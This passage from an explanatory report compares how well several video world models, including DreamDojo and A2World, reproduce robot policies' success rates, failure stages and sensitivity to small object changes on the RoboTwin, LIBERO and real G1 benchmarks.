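| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.08 | −0.05 | 33.5 | 81.7 |
| DreamDojo | −0.31 | −0.12 | 22.4 | 66.7 |
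| Simulator repeated | 0.94 | 0.90 | 6.1 | 9.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a world model can match policies' success rates without faithfully reproducing their failures. The clearest example is DW05, which tracked the policies' success rates fairly well but not the stages at which they failed. The other six models barely tracked even the success rates. These results look much worse than those for Ctrl-World and Veo on real robots, partly because Zhang and colleagues calculated a correlation within each task before averaging. Scores that combine many tasks can hide errors that cancel out.

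In one task, the robot had to arrange three blocks by size. A policy called FastWAM failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of reference attempts and failed while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo's videos, those rates were 6% and 46%. The total failure rates were much closer, at 88% in the reference attempts and 76% in the videos, so most of the error was not visible in the success rate. DreamDojo seems to have overestimated success at grasping and underestimated it at placing. Five of the other six models also showed too few failures at that grasp, between 6% and 30%.

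On LIBERO, DreamDojo made the opposite error, showing too many failures. In tasks that began with picking up a can of soup, three policies failed at that step in 18%, 36% and 26% of reference attempts, compared with 100%, 100% and 98% in DreamDojo's videos. Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on expert demonstrations for each simulator, so a strong success prior should have produced too many successful grasps in both simulators. A model that leaves objects nearly still, as some did in Zhao and colleagues' tests, would make every grasp fail.

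### Small changes that make a policy fail

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the world models could predict when a policy would stop working. They moved, turned or resized one object in small steps and looked for neighboring settings where the policy's success rate differed by at least 30 points. They chose 60 such pairs in each simulator and remeasured the reference success rates with new random seeds.

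In RoboTwin, the best model for each kind of change identified the less reliable setting 69% of the time for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size. No single model was best for all three. The models underestimated how much the success rate changed in 400 of 420 comparisons. For example, one policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0% when a bottle's orientation changed from −60 to −80 degrees. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points.

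The choice of pairs accounts for some of this underestimation. Zhang and colleagues selected settings on either side of a sharp drop in the reference simulator. A world model that puts the same drop one step later predicts no change between the two settings. Running the models on the whole range of settings would show whether they miss the drop or only misplace it.

A model that underestimates the effect of a change can either overrate or underrate the policy. It can predict success in both settings, which would make a fragile policy look reliable, or failure in both. In one LIBERO example, turning a book another 10 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 70%, but three models predicted 0% at both angles. Across LIBERO, no model correctly predicted which setting was less reliable in more than 17.5% of cases for any kind of change, with predicted ties counted as errors.

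The results on the real G1 robot varied by task. The average type error ranged from 9 to 24 points across six models, and the stage error from 34 to 83 points. Without repeated runs on the robot, it is unclear how much of this was chance. A2World reproduced the differences in failure types between policies better than any other model for sweeping up trash, with a correlation of 0.51, but its correlation for collecting clothes was the lowest of the six, at −0.21. Both figures are uncertain because each task had only four policies, but they are a reason to check a world model against real trials on each new task before using it to choose a policy.
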